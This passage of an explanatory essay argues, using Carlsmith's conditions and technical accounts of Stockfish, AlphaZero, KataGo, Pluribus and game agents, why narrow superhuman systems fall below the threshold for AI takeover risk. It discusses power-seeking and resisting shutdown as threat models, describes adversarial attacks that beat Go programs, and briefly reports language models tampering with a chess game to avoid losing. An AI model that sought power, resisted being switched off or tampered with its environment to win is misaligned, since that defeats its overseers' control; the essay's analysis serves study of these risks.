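# Why chess engines, AlphaFold and other narrow superhuman AI systems fall below the threshold for takeover risk

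## The threshold and the conditions it sets

Computer programs have played chess better than any human for years, and almost nobody fears that they will take power from people. AlphaZero, which DeepMind revealed in 2017, learned the game in less than 24 hours without studying any human games, then decisively beat Stockfish, the reigning computer champion. It could easily beat all of humanity playing together, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), but its skill at chess gave it no power over people.

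In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the prominent researchers who think that AI may threaten humanity's existence. He adds that many of their colleagues express sympathy with that view in surveys, though he criticises the main argument for it himself. Even people who want to halt much of AI development do not propose halting chess programs. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for preventing the development of general human-level AI and anything beyond it, classes chess programs separately as "narrow AI", together with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

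### Narrow and superhuman

Narrowness may fully explain why these systems fall below the threshold, but checking this requires a definition of the word. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Google DeepMind, offers a widely usable one. It sorts AI systems by how well they perform and by how many kinds of task they can handle. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks.) The performance scale runs from "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to "superhuman", which means better than every human. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

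Morris and colleagues' table lists AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI. One level down, at the 99th percentile, it lists Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. They call these placements approximate, and the exact level matters little here. "Superhuman" describes only performance at the task in question, so Stockfish qualifies for its chess even though it can't do anything else.

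*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, reserves the term "superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all domains of human activity. It excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo by name because each is superhuman in a single domain.

Calling these systems narrow does not explain why they should be harmless, since a narrow system can still be dangerous. A program that did nothing except break into computers, and did it better than any human, would share a cell of the table with Stockfish, but few people would consider the two equally safe. An explanation of takeover risk therefore has to identify which properties make an AI system a candidate for taking power.

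### Carlsmith's three conditions

A leading formulation, according to Thorstad, is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. It sets out a six-step argument about the period up to 2070: (1) people become able to build AI systems of a certain kind; (2) they have strong incentives to do so; (3) such systems are much harder to build if they must avoid unwanted power-seeking than if they must merely look good enough to use; (4) some of those in use seek power in unintended ways; (5) the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) this loss is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six steps at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

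After its opening step, Carlsmith's argument concerns only systems "of a certain kind". These systems must have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a very high level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. Someone who can talk almost anyone into almost anything will probably gain money, allies or political office, whereas being the world's fastest solver of Rubik's cubes brings little power.

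The system must also come close to fully automating the power-granting task. A pocket calculator beats every engineer at arithmetic, but it does not do engineering. Similarly, a program that performs one step of a research project brilliantly but leaves the rest to people does not automate research. Many smaller systems can have the required capability together by interacting. The list of relevant tasks can also change. Hacking, for example, gave no one power before there were computers to break into. Carlsmith concedes that the link between performance at a task and real-world power can shift dramatically as society and technology change.

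Carlsmith says that his capability condition leans towards being necessary for danger rather than sufficient. It deliberately includes weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and he doubts that one exists. A system that meets the condition may therefore still be harmless. If a system clearly fails it, that is a real reason to set the takeover worry aside, though the reason is only as strong as the argument for the condition, and Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise. The condition doesn't require human-level AI or superintelligence, so showing that a system is not superintelligent doesn't show that it falls below the threshold.

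Agentic planning means making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, using a world model, which is whatever the system uses internally to predict the results of its actions. Carlsmith gives the example of a traveller going from New York to San Francisco, who works out which actions lead to which results, picks the ones that lead to San Francisco, and carries them out. Pulling a hand off a hot stove doesn't count, because it is a reflex. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in this sense either, unless it chose those words to advance some objective.

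The condition is otherwise broad. The objective can last for only a single task, and nobody needs to have written it down as a formula. The system does not have to plan all the time or have any particular opportunities to act, so even a program that can only answer questions may qualify. Under Carlsmith's test, a system counts as a planner if thinking of it as one predicts its behaviour well enough.

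A system has strategic awareness if it plans using models that are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith suggests testing for this by asking what would happen if the system gained extra computing power, and what would happen if it resisted being switched off. A strategically aware system could answer about as well as a person can. Strategic awareness comes in degrees. A new employee may organise her own work superbly but have no idea who sets the budget or decides on promotions, so her plans don't take office politics into account. A year later she knows what control of the budget would let her do, and her plans can begin to include getting it.

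### Where existing systems fall

Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero as agentic planners. MuZero, a DeepMind system, learns its own model of a game, such as chess, Go or an Atari video game, and uses it to choose moves. Various self-driving cars probably qualify as well. Thermostats and forest fires do not, however reliably they bring about a certain outcome, because they do nothing close to planning with a model.

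On these definitions, AlphaGo is no threat because it lacks strategic awareness, not because it can't plan. Its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith names only AlphaGo here, but the same reason applies to AlphaZero and to MuZero, whose learned model covers only the game it is playing. He thinks self-driving cars also fall short, since they combine a rather impoverished map of the route with short-term predictions about traffic, though he says he has not investigated this.

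AlphaStar, DeepMind's player for the video game StarCraft, carries out complex and flexible strategies over long stretches of play. Carlsmith leaves open whether it does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and choosing based on them. Impressive long-range behaviour is thus weak evidence of planning. Carlsmith is generally wary of this inference, and says that claims of the form "humans need this ability for that task, so AI systems will too" have a poor track record.

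### Why power would matter to a machine

Carlsmith chose the conditions because of instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for reaching almost any goal, so very different agents have reason to pursue them. Staying in operation is one example, because an agent that has been switched off achieves nothing. Money, information, computing power and influence are others. Carlsmith calls all these general-purpose means "power", and suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. An agent can seek power in this sense without wanting to dominate anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI system that manages a company's supply chain, where acquiring resources and keeping options open would be effective ways to make the supply chain efficient.

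The three conditions follow fairly directly from this. A system that does not plan towards objectives will not seek power just because it would help with an objective. A planner will not seek power over people if its world model contains nothing that corresponds to such power. And humans can stop a system that seeks power but is bad at everything that confers it.

Thorstad distinguishes two claims that defenders of the power-seeking argument tend to conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve its goals, and the second is that the agent will therefore pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently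 disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish it. Some mathematical theorems show that in certain models of decision-making, the best policies tend to preserve options or gain power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that these theorems do not show that a system produced by training will follow those policies.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He represents a decision as a tree whose branches end in final outcomes, and assumes the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Because we don't know what the agent wants, he assigns values to the outcomes at random, without favouring any in advance. A goal is convergent if an agent with such values would be more likely than not to pursue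 it. Power, on several definitions, passes this test to varying degrees. But no convergent goal ranks every pair of options. Often neither of two choices gives more power than the other in the relevant sense, and then the theory predicts nothing unless we know what the agent values. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith concedes that he left the idea too amorphous in some of his earlier work. An agent may have some reason to seek power but stronger reasons not to. He describes an employee who could try to steal 10 million dollars by hacking her company's payment system, with an even chance of success. She would have to lie and steal, then live on the run, and she may like her job. Time also matters, since an AI system that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to seize extra computing power and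 use it.

The critics doubt that a system that meets the three conditions will seek power, and Carlsmith's revision adds requirements to the original list. Neither gives a reason to expect power-seeking from a narrow system that cannot represent power at all. Carlsmith does say in a footnote to his 2021 report that the argument might work with less emphasis on planning and more on how habits learned in training carry over to new situations, though he thinks it is strongest with planning included.

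### Takeover, misuse and accident

The threshold concerns only takeover risk, the risk that AI systems seek and keep power over humans against human wishes. Misuse risk and accident risk need separate treatment. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use a system to cause harm. Accident risk is the risk that a system causes harm, through malfunction or side effect, that no human or machine was aiming for.

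The split simplifies one from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which sorts harms largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent: the user (misuse), the AI system (misalignment) or nobody (mistakes). The paper also sets aside "structural" harms, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems and which no single party could have prevented.

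An electricity grid can illustrate all three risks. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an AI agent running the grid causes a power cut by overloading a transmission line that it does not know needs maintenance. This is an accident, whereas a hacker using an AI system to attack the grid would be misuse. Carlsmith adds a case in which the designers want electricity to reach two towns, but flaws in the system's objectives lead it to supply only one during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain or keep anything, and engineers can correct it. There would be a takeover risk if the system hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying its favoured town, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it.

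Other classifications group AI risks differently. Shah and colleagues count as misalignment any harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, a much wider class than takeover. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* summarises an expert report that lists possible loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability.

Carlsmith treats takeover separately because ordinary damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power. This justifies treating the risks separately, but not ignoring the others. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, an error can have large consequences without any planning against human opposition. Morris and colleagues expect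 the risks from narrow AI, at every level of performance, to stem more from what humans do with it.

### Four questions for a narrow system

Carlsmith's conditions lead to three questions about any narrow system. The first is whether its domain grants power. The answer looks easy for chess but much less so for protein science or share trading, and a yes counts for little if the system performs only a fragment of the work. The second is whether the system plans, meaning that it chooses actions by their predicted results, or only turns an input into an output. The third is how far its world model extends, whether to the edge of a board, to the other traders in a market, or to the people who can switch it off.

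How much harm a planner could do also depends on what it can do outside itself. Carlsmith does not make this a condition, since his planners need no particular opportunities to act. Morris and colleagues likewise distinguish a system's capability from the autonomy its users give it, and stress that the interface and setting substantially affect risk. A chess engine by itself returns a move, but if it is connected to a robot arm it can also move a piece on a physical board. A trading program with access to an exchange can spend its owner's money before anyone checks what it is doing.

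## Chess and Go engines

A chess engine takes a position and returns a move. It is a planner in Carlsmith's sense because it chooses the move by generating possible continuations, scoring the positions they lead to, and working back to the move with the best prospects.

### Alpha-beta search in Stockfish

Stockfish, a free program that volunteers maintain, uses a method called alpha-beta search. It lists the legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. It scores each final position and works backward, taking the highest score where it is Stockfish's turn and the lowest where it is the opponent's, on the assumption that each side plays its best move.

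A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) leads to about 700 million final positions. Alpha-beta search reduces that number without changing the result. Suppose the program has established that move A leaves White half a pawn ahead against the best defence. It then finds that one of Black's replies to move B wins a knight. B is therefore worse than A, and the program drops it without checking whether Black has an even better reply. This saves the most work when the program examines the strongest moves first, so Stockfish uses a quick, shallow search to order the moves for each deeper search.

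Other shortcuts are less safe. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several in the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat. One of them ended the search of a position if it would still look good enough after the player passed, on the assumption that some real move must be at least as good. That assumption fails in positions where every move makes things worse for the player.

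The scores come from an evaluation function. In that older version it was a weighted sum of human-designed features, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network, NNUE. The Stockfish blog explains that it assigns each position a value, which alpha-beta search then uses. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero.

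### Self-play and tree search in AlphaZero

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but chose them more selectively. It relied on one large neural network with two outputs. The first was a probability for each move, indicating how promising the move looked before any search. The second was a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimated how the game would end.

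The search consists of many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows one move after another down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move on the way there. At each step down the tree, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

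Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network initially gave it, n is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and N is the total number of simulations for all moves in that position. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. The search can therefore select a move because its average value is high, because the network gave it a high probability, or because few simulations have gone through it.

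In this example, a position has two candidate moves, a quiet rook move and a knight sacrifice. We set c to 1, and all the other numbers are invented. The network initially gave the rook move a probability of 0.6 and the sacrifice 0.4. Of the 100 simulations so far, 84 have gone through the rook move, with an average value of 0.50, and 16 through the sacrifice, with an average value of 0.40.

- Rook move: 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/85 = 0.57
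- Knight sacrifice: 0.40 + 0.4 × 10/17 = 0.64

The next simulation explores the sacrifice, even though its average is lower. If that simulation ends in a bad position worth −0.8, the sacrifice's average falls to 0.33 and its total to about 0.55, so the search returns to the rook move. If it ends well, the sacrifice gets more simulations. When the search stops, AlphaZero plays the move with the most simulations.

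Training uses the same search. The network starts with random settings, and the program plays against itself, running 800 simulations for every move. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce an error with two main parts:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part compares the value v that the network predicted with the game's result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The second compares the network's move probabilities p with the proportions π in which the search visited each move. A further small term discourages large weights. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own, so the network is trained to imitate the search, and the next search starts from better predictions. Chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, which Silver and colleagues generated on 5,000 specialised processors. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours.

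The same algorithm has produced players for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but each game had its own separately trained network. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. So a fairly general learning method still produced narrow players.

### How strong the engines are

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

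E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. In its 100-game match with Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 0.64 per game, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 100 points. With a gap of 800 points, the exponent in the Elo formula is −2, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player could expect roughly two draws in 100 games and no wins.

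Stockfish 18 is rated about 800 Elo points above the best humans, whose ratings are somewhat above 2,800. Computer Chess Index (2026) rated that version between 3,553 and 3,665 in March, depending on the time allowed. The comparison is rough because Elo ratings describe results within a pool of players who meet one another. FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, rates people on tournaments such as the Sinquefield Cup, while engine lists rate programs on games against other programs.

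The same engine's rating also varies between lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports the results of a volunteer testing group. Stockfish 18 is rated 4,093 on the group's list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the back row of pieces, and 3,829 on its list for Chess324, a variant with a more limited shuffle. If the formula applied across lists, a Stockfish 18 rated 4,093 would score about 96 per cent against a Stockfish 18 rated 3,553.

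The engine Reckless leads Stockfish 18 by 8 points on the Fischer Random list, which is within the margin of error, and Leela is close behind at 4,080. On the Chess324 list, Stockfish 18 leads Reckless by 7. The group was only starting to test Stockfish 19 that week. According to the Stockfish team, it gains up to 44 points on its predecessor, which means an expected score of about 0.56 against it, and it is probably the strongest engine of late 2026.

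### What the networks represent

Programmers wrote the tree search to plan. The neural network might also look ahead, or it might only recognise patterns. Researchers can investigate this using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. Without search, its network has a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess.

For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that a chess-playing network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they slightly altered the board to make the right move less attractive. They ran the network on both boards and copied its internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original run. If the network's answer then got much worse, it must have needed the information in the numbers that were replaced.

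Overwriting the network's internal numbers for most squares had little effect. The main exception was the square where the player's piece would land on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. Overwriting that square in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct move by an amount that would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13 per cent. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the player's next-turn move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same classifier applied to a network with random settings.

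The puzzles were unusually hard, and the network had solved them all, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked further ahead and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, though the trace of the seventh was faint. Cruz also found that the network represents alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other.

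Leela's network sometimes finds the right move but does not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes 8,648 puzzles in which the network's intermediate layers had the solution but its final output did not. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate. The look-ahead worked as usual, but the last layers favoured safer moves, often passing over a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. The full engine also finds the missed moves if it searches for long enough.

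Look-ahead emerged in Leela's network without being programmed, because it helped predict good moves. Other narrow systems could also do some planning inside their networks, even with no search routine around them.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be decoded from AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that humans lack. They looked for patterns of internal activity that distinguished lines AlphaZero's search preferred from lines it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improve, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then discarded patterns that human games could account for just as well.

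Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. Three improved from 0 to 5 correct answers out of 12, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small pawn move and later gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, gaining a long-term advantage that depends on that pawn. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had four participants and no comparison group, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

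AlphaZero apparently contains chess knowledge that the best players had not worked out. Both studies found only chess concepts, but they searched for nothing else, so their results are weak evidence about what else the network contains. The program's inputs are better evidence, and the last part of this section covers them.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Engines can also fail in ways that no competent human would. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

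The resulting adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays far better than the best humans. It steers KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often falls sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

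KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from such ring positions. That stopped the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries. The first was the developers' own method, after more training. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

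| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence (Wang and colleagues) | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo of May 2023, trained on ring positions (Wang and colleagues) | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training (Tseng and colleagues) | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence (Tseng and colleagues) | 65,536 | 42% |
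| Vision transformer (Tseng and colleagues) | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences meant that attacks took more compute, and some adversaries that easily beat a shallow search almost always lost to a deeper one. Defending against one known attack took little compute. But every defended program still lost to some variant of the ring, even though people who know the trick find the variants easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely explore such positions.

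"Superhuman" therefore describes a program's results against the kinds of opponents and positions it usually faces. Such a blind spot would be a serious accident risk in a system that controlled something important. But it isn't what keeps Go programs below the takeover threshold, because a KataGo with no blind spots would play better Go and be no closer to seeking power.

### Why an engine does not seek computing power

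Chess and Go engines don't try to acquire computing power, although instrumental convergence seems to imply that they should if computing power is useful for almost any goal and they plan towards winning. More computing power would raise an engine's chances of winning. AlphaZero played better when Silver and colleagues gave it more time, and KataGo resists the ring attack better with more simulations.

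The chess version of AlphaZero receives no input that represents a computer, an operator or an off switch. Its input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8 squares. Of these, 112 record the latest eight positions, with 14 grids for each: six for the player's types of piece, six for the opponent's, and two for repetitions. The other seven give the player's colour, the move count, both sides' castling rights (four grids) and the number of moves without progress.

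The possible actions are just as limited. The network produces a probability for each of 4,672 moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways of moving a piece), and the program sets the illegal ones to zero. The search applies the rules of chess to a position and a legal move to get the next position, so every branch of its tree is a sequence of legal chess moves. It cannot evaluate a plan that includes acquiring a second processor, because no move acquires one and no position records having one.

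The objective also depends only on the game. A finished game counts as −1, 0 or +1. Closing the program mid-game doesn't correspond to any position in its search, so the program can't count it as a loss or choose moves to avoid it.

Computing power enters the search formula indirectly, through N, the number of simulations already run. Silver and colleagues set the limits themselves, at 800 simulations per move in training and one minute per move in the match. Many engines ration their time over a whole game, but they follow rules that programmers wrote, and those rules can't obtain more time or a faster machine.

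Even if Leela's network learned to look ahead without anyone intending it, it doesn't follow that a network could also learn to seek resources, because training can only reinforce behaviour that affects the results. Look-ahead changes which move the network prefers, and so who wins. No output of the network changes how much hardware it runs on, so none of AlphaZero's 44 million training games could have rewarded an attempt to get more hardware. The same is true of MuZero, even though it learns a model of the game.

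The Stockfish team invites people to donate hours or days of processor time to the engine's development, and people are presumably more willing to donate when the engine is strong. The engine's play therefore has some influence on the computing power that goes into its successors. But this influence depends on people, and nothing in the engine represents them. By contrast, some language models have tampered with a chess game to avoid losing, and those models could at least represent the files that the game depended on.

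For chess and Go engines, the answer to one of the four questions in the previous section is yes, and the answer to the other three is no. An engine plans, in its search and to some extent in its network. But its domain grants little power, since winning at chess or Go brings titles and prize money but hardly any control over other people. It also models only the game and can act only by choosing moves. A thousand times more hardware would make it play better without changing any of these answers. Because engines lack all three properties, however, we can't tell from them whether lacking just one would be enough to keep a system harmless.

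## Agents for poker, strategy games and simulated worlds

Unlike chess, some games resemble tasks on Carlsmith's list of power-granting tasks. Poker players bluff, StarCraft players run an economy and an army, and Diplomacy players talk their rivals into alliances. AI agents now play all these games well, and a few play better than any human. But Carlsmith's condition concerns tasks that bring power in today's world, so these skills count toward it only if they also work outside the game.

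### Poker and regret matching

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so the value of a bet depends on what other hands the bettor might have. If a player bets heavily only with strong cards, opponents soon learn to fold. Good players therefore mix their actions in chosen proportions. Poker programs find these proportions by calculating regret, which is how much better another action would have done than the one taken.

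In regret matching, the player adds up the regret for each action over all past rounds, ignores any action whose total is negative, and plays the rest with probabilities proportional to their totals. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the player opens with rock and loses to paper. Paper would have scored one point more and scissors two points more, so in the next round the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The table continues this example for two more rounds.

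| Player's move | Opponent's move | Total regret: rock, paper, scissors | Next probabilities: rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Paper | Scissors | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Equal probabilities are the right answer here because no opponent can beat them on average. Real runs take much longer, and the probabilities keep swinging from round to round, but their average over all rounds settles. If both players follow the rule in a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the averages approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

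*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em and was trained with a relative of this method. Pluribus began by playing at random against copies of itself. After each practice hand, it reviewed one player's decisions, calculated how much more or less each alternative would have earned, and added that amount to the alternative's regret. Full poker has too many situations for this, so Pluribus considered at most 14 bet sizes at each decision and treated similar hands as identical. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, or about $144 of cloud computing, and produced a rough strategy for the whole game.

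During play, Pluribus refines this strategy by searching a limited distance ahead. The search assumes that each player may then continue with any of four strategies, which are the rough strategy and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding and balances its bets across those hands before playing its actual cards. This calculation leads it to bluff by betting on some weak hands, which gives opponents a reason to call when it bets on strong ones. It can calculate how often to bluff without any information about the people at the table.

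Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five poker professionals, drawn from thirteen who had each won more than $1 million at the game. After a statistical correction for luck, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). Brown and Sandholm call that a very high rate against such players, although the standard error was 2.5 big blinds. In another 10,000 hands, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands.

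Skill at poker earns money, which is a form of power. Brown and Sandholm kept the code for Pluribus, their poker program, private because people play poker commercially. They were concerned about misuse, since a person would have to enter Pluribus in a game and would keep the winnings. Pluribus models cards, bets and chips, but not what the winnings could buy.

### Stratego and other hidden-information games

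Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible starting hands. In the board game Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. DeepNash, the agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the level of human experts but did not surpass the best.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, an agent that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which did not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars.

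Ataraxos uses one network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, and another to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it draws several plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each one, and shifts probability towards the moves that did best. Programs have also surpassed humans at other hidden-information games. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see the whole board.

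These programs reason about what an opponent is concealing, as a general or a negotiator must. But Ataraxos infers only the rank of a piece on a square. It can't model one opponent as more deceptive than another, or represent anyone's reasons for playing.

### StarCraft, Dota 2 and Generals.io

Real-time strategy games also require players to manage an economy and make thousands of quick decisions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned the game by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which was enough to place it above 84 per cent of ranked players. It then spent 44 days in a "league" of agents that trained against one another.

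The league was a remedy for a weakness of self-play. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, so an agent that trains only against its latest self can go round in circles. DeepMind added "exploiter" agents whose only job was to find weaknesses in the others. The main agents also met their hardest past opponents most often. One rule selected an opponent with a probability proportional to

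(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly the rule favours hard ones. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats nine times in ten.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and to a camera view much like a human player's. In anonymous online games, it achieved a rating above 99.8 per cent of ranked players, which is excellent but not superhuman.

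OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it for ten months without data from human games (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It played 80 per cent of its practice games against its current self and the rest against older versions. It earned rewards for winning and for steps along the way, such as collecting resources. It played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without several items, and human-written scripts determined what the heroes bought.

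In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, although opponents abandoned more than 3,000 of those. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning a total of 42 games.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five coped poorly with change unless people helped. The makers of StarCraft replaced some of the game's maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's test. Rather than retrain it, DeepMind tested it only on the four maps that remained. Dota 2's makers kept changing the rules, so OpenAI adapted the old network and resumed training more than twenty times, including for a new version of the game eight days before the match with OG.

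Brown and Sandholm report that people learned to beat both agents as they gained experience against them, and suggest that this may be because the training methods did not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. AlphaStar's official test could not have revealed this weakness, because its opponents did not know they were playing it and could not practise against it.

A newer agent has held up better over a longer period. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a fairly small network for seven days on four graphics processors to play Generals.io, a simpler war game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture the enemy's hidden general. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test and beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. All of these games were one against one.

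The agent earned a reward only for winning, but it still had to learn to gain land and troops, because land produces troops and troops win games. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, though the only resources in its training games were squares on a grid.

It is less clear whether these agents plan than it is for chess engines. AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and the Generals.io agent have no search routine, and their networks turn observations directly into actions. Some planning may still happen inside the networks, as it does in Leela's. In the Generals.io network, Straka and colleagues found a component that appears to track where the enemy general could be. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, the component's focus was on or next to the correct block of squares 79 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a random guess. The researchers did not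 establish that the agent uses this information to choose its moves.

For OpenAI Five, the evidence comes from varying how far ahead training counted rewards. That distance is

H = T / (1 − γ)

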